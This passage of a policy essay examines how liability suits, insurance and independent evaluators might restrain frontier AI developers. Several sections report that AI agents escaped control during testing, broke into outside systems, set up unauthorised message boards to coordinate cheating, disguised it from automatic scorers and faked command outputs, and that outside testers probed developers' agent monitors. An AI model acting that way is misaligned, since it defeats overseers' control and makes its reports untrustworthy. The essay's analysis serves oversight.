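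In this case, a negligence rule discourages haste better than strict liability does. A company that takes the required care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so by waiting it avoids the whole $1 billion of expected loss. But this works only if the company is sure that a court would have required exactly this delay, because any doubt makes release more attractive again.

The asbestos cases show that a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts has paid most victims only a small part of what their claims were worth. An AI catastrophe could be worse, since it might leave no claimants alive or no working court, and the threat of a lawsuit does not make a company any more careful about such an outcome.

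### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that courts get around this problem by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part. The injured patients can sue, and their case shows that the system might have done far worse if it had been more capable or had a larger goal. Punitive damages would make the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one could bankrupt it or destroy the courts.

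Awards for near misses could be enough to offset what a developer loses by waiting. Suppose there are twenty such near misses for every catastrophe, so the delay also cuts their yearly chance from 2% to 1%. An award of $50 billion for each near miss would add $0.5 billion to what the delay saves, and a developer worth $1 trillion would break even by waiting. For the developer to gain as much from the delay as society does, $5 billion, each award would have to be $450 billion. BP survived a bill of more than $50 billion for Macondo.

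American law makes awards that large hard to win. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, that would limit the award to less than $1 billion. In an earlier case the court considered the harm a defendant *could* have caused, which supports Weil's argument, but no court has applied that reasoning to a disaster of this size.

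A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability. If the jury's estimate were too high, developers might hold back useful models, especially since much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. But a court that ignores the risk is treating it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

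I find the effect on reporting a more serious problem.

Under Weil's scheme, a developer that reports a near miss would give evidence to people who might sue it for billions, so the scheme could discourage the reporting that other safeguards rely on. It also depends on near misses happening. If a model behaved well until it was able to do great harm, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand.

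### What the chatbot suits have shown

The main rulings so far concern chatbots and mental health. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a federal judge in Florida let her claims of negligence and failure to warn go ahead, and was cautious about extending free-speech protection to a chatbot's output. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on these questions.

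Proving the cause is difficult in such cases. OpenAI argued in response to the Raines that their son's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Lawyers can at least read a user's conversations with a chatbot, but if a terrorist group made a biological weapon with help from several models, it might be impossible to tell which model's help had been decisive.

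It is also harder to hold a developer liable when a user harms someone else, because courts often excuse a company from paying for another person's crime if it could not have foreseen it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. A developer would probably argue the same after a biological attack. This defence would be harder to use for a break-in by agents the developer was running itself.

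Courts are also slow. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under one judge and paused them all until that judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Adam Raine's father opposed it. None of the twelve appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. By then OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so a verdict on its design will come too late to affect that model. Not every suit has been paused, though. In April a federal judge refused to halt a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg while a state court considered whether ChatGPT had contributed to his killing his mother, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

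Judges can act much faster when they order a company to do something specific. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. About a week later, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

The suits probably have changed how companies treat young users. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls a month later. Between those two steps, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s about a year after Garcia sued. Regulators, senators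 and reporters were pressing the companies at the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the suits alone. The changes also affected products already on sale, and there is no public evidence that fear of a lawsuit has made a developer postpone a frontier model.

### California against OpenAI

The suit that Bonta filed on 16 November 2026 comes closer to that question, because it concerns how OpenAI tests models before release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and missed signs that agents had escaped. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI withheld details from investigators, although the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times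 during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California relies on two laws. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither law requires the state to show that somebody was injured, so the small damage from the break-in matters less than it would in a private suit.

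The state wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, surrender profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations, the penalties could reach $400,000, or about four minutes of revenue for the $50 billion developer in the earlier example. A court could also count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties calculated that way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants.

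The state has also asked for a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. Such an order could matter more than the money, since a judge could forbid certain tests until OpenAI had better isolation and monitoring. But getting one may take years. California cities and counties sued paint manufacturers in 2000, arguing that lead paint was a public nuisance, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

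OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Hand's ruling on the tugs suggests that a shared problem is a weak defence if a reasonable precaution was available. The reply is stronger as a complaint about fairness, because an order against OpenAI alone would slow it but not its rivals. OpenAI announced many of the new safeguards in August, before Bonta opened his investigation, so the suit cannot have caused those.

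### Should obeying a safety law be a defence?

A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if the company meets certain conditions. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one that would protect developers of AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if the developers published technical details of their models. A Californian bill of the same year, SB 813, would have given developers a defence in injury suits if an approved private body had certified their models. Neither bill passed that year.

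Supporters of a safe harbour argue that juries judge a decision with hindsight, so even a careful company cannot predict what it will owe. A safe harbour makes that cost predictable and can reward companies for accepting outside checks. Its value to the public depends on who sets the conditions. Under SB 53 each developer writes its own safety framework, so if following the framework were a complete defence, each developer would set the limits of its own liability.

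American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of care, but not as proof. They make some exceptions where a regulator has examined a product closely. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked most state-law suits over medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most rigorous review. A year later it allowed a suit over a drug whose warning label the agency had approved. Given these rulings, an AI developer that has only published a report has little claim to protection from lawsuits.

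In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei similarly thinks developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI law. He also rejects the view that liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. But Amodei's rule is ordinary negligence, so the public would still bear whatever risk remains after a developer has taken reasonable care.

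A narrower protection would bar plaintiffs from using AI incident reports as evidence in damages suits. This would remove one reason for developers not to report near misses, without shielding them from liability for harm. Federal law already treats the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports this way, and plaintiffs can still sue the airline and prove the facts in other ways.

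## Can insurers restrain the companies they cover?

A company that fears a damages award usually buys liability insurance. The insurer then has its own money at stake, and it can demand precautions that no court or legislature has ordered. But the insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if insurers prevent more accidents than moral hazard causes.

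### How an insurer regulates

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate some risks better than governments do, because they have better information and a stronger reason to use it. Once a customer has paid for a policy, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it prevents.

The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* describes the tools insurers use to make their customers more careful. Before selling a policy, an insurer makes the applicant answer a long questionnaire and may check the answers on site. It charges careful customers less. Car insurers, for example, give a 20% discount for an antitheft transmitter. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how operators build and run their landfills. After an accident, an insurer can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application.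 An insurer can also refuse to sell cover, or sell it only to companies that adopt certain precautions, which is a serious threat to a company that cannot do business uninsured.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers mostly reduce risk that insurance itself has added. Suppose an uninsured company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year. After it buys insurance, it takes less care, and the chance rises to 3%. The insurer then inspects the plant and gets the chance down to 2.2%, which is still higher than before the company was insured.

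*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects evidence both for and against the idea that insurers reduce risk. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Another found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance, where people take less care because they are insured. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the article.

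One study looked at leaks from underground fuel tanks, which are closer to the kind of accident that matters here. A public fund in Michigan used to pay for cleaning up these leaks. After the state closed the fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%, because insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. However, the fund was itself a kind of insurance that charged careful and careless owners the same. The result shows that pricing by risk works better than a flat charge, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

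### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test for AI, since in both fields the technology changes quickly and one flaw can affect many customers at once. For years, cyber insurers sold cover without closely checking customers' security. Around 2020 they lost heavily to ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays. They raised their prices and began to insist on precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make this standard practice. In 2022 the insurer Travelers enforced the requirement by going to court to void the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

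Researchers have been less impressed with the rest of insurers' record. Trout cites a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, who found that insurers were using more data and technology to price cyber cover, but that this had a minimal and largely symbolic effect on their behaviour. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue, based on the record of cyber insurance, that insurers would struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company.

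They also describe how insurers can make customers less safe. A liability insurer saves money when its customer avoids blame, even if the harm still happens. After a breach, an insurer often sends in lawyers, who run the technical investigation in a way that keeps damaging findings out of court. The customer and the insurer then pay out less, but other companies don't learn what went wrong.

Multi-factor authentication was also an easy precaution to demand, because it is cheap and insurers can check it. Frontier models have no equally simple safeguard. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by the risk specialist Erin Kenneally that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in the claim, but the figure suggests that insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber questionnaires.

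### What a policy limit does to the incentive

Every liability policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose an insurer covers a frontier developer up to $1 billion, and better safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The safeguards would reduce the insurer's expected claims by 0.05% of $1 billion, or $0.5 million a year, whether the catastrophe would do $2 billion of harm or $10 trillion.

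The one-month delay in the earlier liability example had the same effect on risk and cost the developer $1 billion.

| Who bears the loss | Most it can lose | Expected yearly saving from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $5 billion |
| Developer worth $1 trillion, strict liability | $1 trillion | $0.5 billion |
| Insurers providing $20 billion of cover | $20 billion | $10 million |
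| Insurer with a $1 billion limit | $1 billion | $0.5 million |

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Even if the insurer with the $1 billion limit passed on its whole saving to the developer as a discount, that would offset only one two-thousandth of the delay's cost.

Actual discounts might be larger, because insurers charge far more than the expected claims when they don't understand a risk. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6 to 10% of the policy limit for AI catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. A developer that convinced its insurer it had halved the risk might save $12 million a year, about two hours of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion annually.

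A low coverage limit also keeps moral hazard small. A developer worth $1 trillion with a $1 billion policy still has 99.9% of its value at risk in a catastrophe, so the policy hardly changes its incentive to be more or less careful.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers usually set prices by counting past losses. AI has caused no catastrophes to count, and each new model may fail in ways the last one did not. Insurers can model the causes of losses instead, as they do for hurricanes, but this costs more. According to Trout, insurers in a new market prefer to sell small policies and learn from the claims. That approach is useless if the first large claim could be a catastrophe.

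Losses may also come all at once. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim on each, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. But suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and a single fault affects them all. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It has to hold far more capital to cover that year, or exclude such losses from its policies.

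Competition between insurers makes prevention less rewarding. If one insurer pays experts to make a customer safer, a rival that didn't pay for them can offer that customer a lower price. When insurers are short of business, they may also charge too little and ask too few questions, much as competition neutralised the marine underwriters Rasmussen studied.

### Businesses that use AI are losing cover

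Until recently, most ordinary business policies did not mention AI, and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers are now adding exclusions, which remove cover for harm involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers have not checked theirs. Other insurers have left their wording unchanged, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026,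 *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

Allen worries that this retreat will slow the adoption of AI. It may, but it is a poor way to make AI safer, because a blanket exclusion treats businesses that test their AI systems carefully the same as those that don't, and so doesn't reward them for taking care.

Specialist insurers come closer to what Ben-Shahar and Logue had in mind. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for AIUC, lists Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among AIUC's competitors. AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and outside auditors test agents against it. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it. Its policy, launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025, can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did when assessed.

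These policies mainly cover everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information, which happen often enough for insurers to gather data, so pricing should improve. But the policies restrain the businesses that deploy AI agents more than the developers that decide when a frontier model is ready.

### Developers carry most of their own risk

Little is publicly known about frontier developers' own insurance. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to go public. The company warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related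 incident'*. Insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is about two days of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

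Developers this large can manage without an insurer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. That is more than six times the most cover it could probably buy. Trout expects that if the law required insurance, companies such as Google and Microsoft would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive can pay claims, but it is unlikely to tell its parent to delay a model.

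### How nuclear power made insurance compulsory

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers would not offer enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which has since developed into a system with two layers of cover.

The operator of a large reactor must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the Price-Anderson Act caps the industry's liability at that sum. Congress has promised to consider how to address any further harm, but has not promised to pay for it.

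Plant operators must buy the first layer of coverage, and American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells it, has no competitors to undercut it. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. This is the sort of insurer Ben-Shahar and Logue hoped for, but its effect on safety is hard to measure because federal inspectors also watch the plants and can order them to shut down. The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about safety at every other plant, and operators also review one another's plants.

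Critics call the cap a subsidy, since operators pay nothing to insure the harm above it. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, more than ten times what the American system would provide. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such disasters are. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008.

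Supporters reply that victims get something in return. After a serious enough accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Insurers can also pay quickly, as they did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when evacuated families began receiving money within days. That accident cost insurers only about $71 million in total, however, far too little to reach the second layer.

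### Would it work for frontier AI?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent for compulsory AI insurance. In the 2025 article, Trout argues that requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the biggest developers would use captives (insurers they own themselves). Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes, which insurers could not exclude, and would forbid captives.

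Trout expects insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of such cover. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force insurers into a pool if no mutual was formed.

Premiums would do little to restrain developers under this plan. With a $2 billion limit, halving a 0.1% risk saves the insurer $1 million a year. Even a premium of 10%, or $200 million, is only a day and a half of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. The plan therefore has to rely on insurers inspecting developers, setting conditions and refusing cover. If a developer could not legally operate without cover, an insurer that refused it would have a power over releases that neither California nor New York has given its officials.

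But Trout does not want a shortage of insurance to halt AI development, and a pool that has to insure every developer cannot turn away a careless one. The pool could set conditions, but somebody would still have to decide whether a developer that broke them must stop. Giving that decision to a private insurer would be hard to defend without a public body to hear appeals. The government would then have most of a licensing system anyway, with insurers doing the inspections.

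A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have the expertise that ordinary insurers lack, since the developers could lend it engineers. Its owners would share the cost of one another's disasters, but they would also be the companies the insurer was supposed to restrain. Nuclear utilities mostly sold power in separate regions, so they lost little by helping each other run safer plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so they would have more to lose by helping each other.

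Trout also warns that a monopoly insurer can keep claims down by keeping safety standards low, because courts often judge care by what the rest of an industry does. Strict liability would remove that incentive. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian policy group that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their accidents unless the law first makes them liable.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes that regulators require developers to issue bonds that pay investors a regular return. The developer would set aside money from the sale as collateral, and investors would lose that money if a defined AI catastrophe happened. Since investors could trade the bonds, the price would also give the public a running estimate of the risk. The estimate would be rough because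 investors know less than developers about what happens inside a lab.

The shared layer of Price-Anderson looks more useful for AI than the private insurance layer, because it does not depend on how much insurers are willing to cover. If five developers each agreed to pay up to $20 billion after a catastrophe at any of them, victims would have up to $100 billion, and each company would have a reason to object to a rival's recklessness. The case for copying the liability cap is much weaker. Congress offered it to an industry struggling to attract investment, whereas Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, without any such protection.

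## Can outside testers stay independent?

Courts, insurers and regulators need to know how dangerous a model is, and so far they mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them. An outside tester can offer a second opinion if it has access to the model and the people who built it, and if its staff are skilled enough to find what the developer missed. It has to start early enough for a bad result to affect the release. It must also be free to publish, and its funding can't depend on what it finds. Even then, testing restrains developers only if someone with the power to delay a model acts on the results.

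Outsiders can test what a model can do, such as whether it helps a novice make a dangerous virus. They can also audit whether the developer did what its safety framework promised, so an honest audit of a weak framework can produce a clean report on a dangerous company. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can also look at training, at models the company uses only internally, and at incidents it has not announced.

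### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on how to pay a tester comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

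In the reformed group, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could neither choose its auditor nor withhold the money. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants (back-checks). In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors often wrote down a reading just under the limit, whatever the plant was emitting. In the reformed group, they were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Auditors who worked in both groups in the same year became more honest only at the plants where the new rules applied. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical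 spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also had two advantages that AI evaluators lack. A second technician could repeat the measurement, and the regulator could close a plant that failed. But Gujarat's old system closely resembles current AI practice, where the developer usually chooses who examines it and can decide not to invite them again. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

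### When the company's own staff do the checking

The Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The FAA has good reasons to delegate such work, since Boeing's engineers know its planes better than anyone the FAA could hire, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system for years.

But the MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and that it had found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

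Speaking up about the MAX's new software would have made it more likely that pilots had to train in a simulator, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if they did. The programme also had a countdown clock in a conference room, much like NASA's screen saver. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

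The FAA had expertise and the power to keep the plane on the ground, but much of what it knew came through people Boeing paid. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees itself and made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with them.

### What bank supervisors see

Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks when he promised to admit embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees America's national banks, has long kept teams of examiners in the offices of the largest ones. The examiners can read internal risk reports and question traders without waiting for a scheduled inspection.

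Closer supervision seems to make banks more careful. The economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in 2020 that supervisors spend more hours on a bank if it is among the largest in its Federal Reserve district. They compared these banks with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their districts. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier earnings, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

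But examiners who work inside a bank can still miss problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a small group of traders in London lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners, and that the OCC had not followed up when the bank's routine reports showed the trading unit repeatedly breaking its risk limits.

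Outside testers may also be captured by the developers they test. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He reported in 2009 that they were too deferential to the banks and that staff were afraid to disagree with their superiors. One staff member told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings in which colleagues discussed how gently to raise their concerns. She said the New York Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether it was true.

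Supervisors can also see a problem clearly and do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at the plants it oversees and normally moves them after at most seven years. A new inspector knows the plant less well, but an inspector who is going to leave has less reason to keep the plant's managers happy. AI developers change so fast that seven years would be far too long for an inspector to stay at one.

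### Who tests AI models now?

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, do some of this testing. Both began as "AI safety institutes" in 2023 and took their present names in 2025. Taxpayers fund them, so no developer can cut their budgets, although a government can. Both have relied on voluntary agreements for access to models before release. When they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, they said their time and resources had been limited.

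Non-profits do much of the rest, and METR is the best known of them. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which non-public evidence the public version included, but METR kept editorial control. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises this year in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new weaknesses at both companies, so at least some outsiders are competent enough to find what developers miss.

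METR also reviews developers' arguments. METR (2026) examined an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and then a revised version. This is closer to an audit than a test, though it assesses the company's reasoning rather than its compliance.

Outside testers have often had little time with models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with a new model, whereas one GPT-4 tester had had six months. Testers have also faced restrictions on what they can publish. METR tested GPT-5 that year under a non-disclosure agreement and subject to legal review, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

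### Money from people with shares

METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free model access and computing. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should let it keep operating after a dispute with any one company.

Philanthropic funding also creates conflicts of interest. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from unrestricted donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from unrestricted donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce had done no paid evaluations, and a donor cannot dictate its findings. But the donors' wealth is probably mostly in shares of the companies Transluce examines, so a finding that badly hurt Anthropic could also reduce Transluce's future income.

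Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such ties run through most of the field. The same few foundations fund many of the groups, and people move between the groups and the developers. His second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1, a standard for independence written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't address the worry that an evaluator who writes a harsh report won't be invited back.

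Bak-Coleman's posts show that evaluators have reasons to be lenient, but not that they have been. METR has published several findings that were probably unwelcome to developers. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is still the hardest to answer, because it applies even to an evaluator with no shares, no friends at the company and plenty of money. Random assignment removed that worry in Gujarat, because a plant could not refuse to have a strict auditor back.

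### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders got a chance to investigate after the break-in at Hugging Face. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report, describes a team of two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

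OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. An agent that had decided its task was impossible to solve honestly started a message board on 8 July. Within hours, more than 50 others had posted there, and the group soon found a general way to cheat. The agents then tried to disguise their cheating so that an automatic scorer wouldn't fail them for it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command, though the fakes the team saw were easy to spot.

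The public knows most of this because OpenAI gave the team access, but OpenAI and the team also agreed on limits to the inquiry. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after the 13th. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the questions a regulator would most want to answer: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate.

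A month earlier, METR had argued that such investigations should establish how training gives rise to an agent's motives, as The Decoder reported. The team at OpenAI could not do that. OpenAI had locked away the model behind about 95% of the activity, even from its own researchers, so the team could not run it. The team also had too little time to read everything, so it relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive, though the team had no specific evidence that this was deliberate.

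Air crash investigators are in a stronger position than outside AI testers. The National Transportation Safety Board has a legal right to records and wreckage, and it decides what to investigate. Airlines and manufacturers help with the inquiry but cannot limit it to one week of flights.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and announced on 15 October that the first had started. METR sent six people, and Anthropic gave them desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without giving Anthropic a veto.

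The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

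Anthropic's reason is serious. If the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it would accelerate the race that the evaluators are meant to slow. But the redactions also leave outsiders to trust METR's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who had gone to OpenAI, argued against this sort of arrangement in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view. Otherwise they cannot tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and a developer can hire the friendly one without their noticing.

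Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most are too vague to be true or false. Accountants can check a company's books against agreed rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might escape human control. She therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence first.

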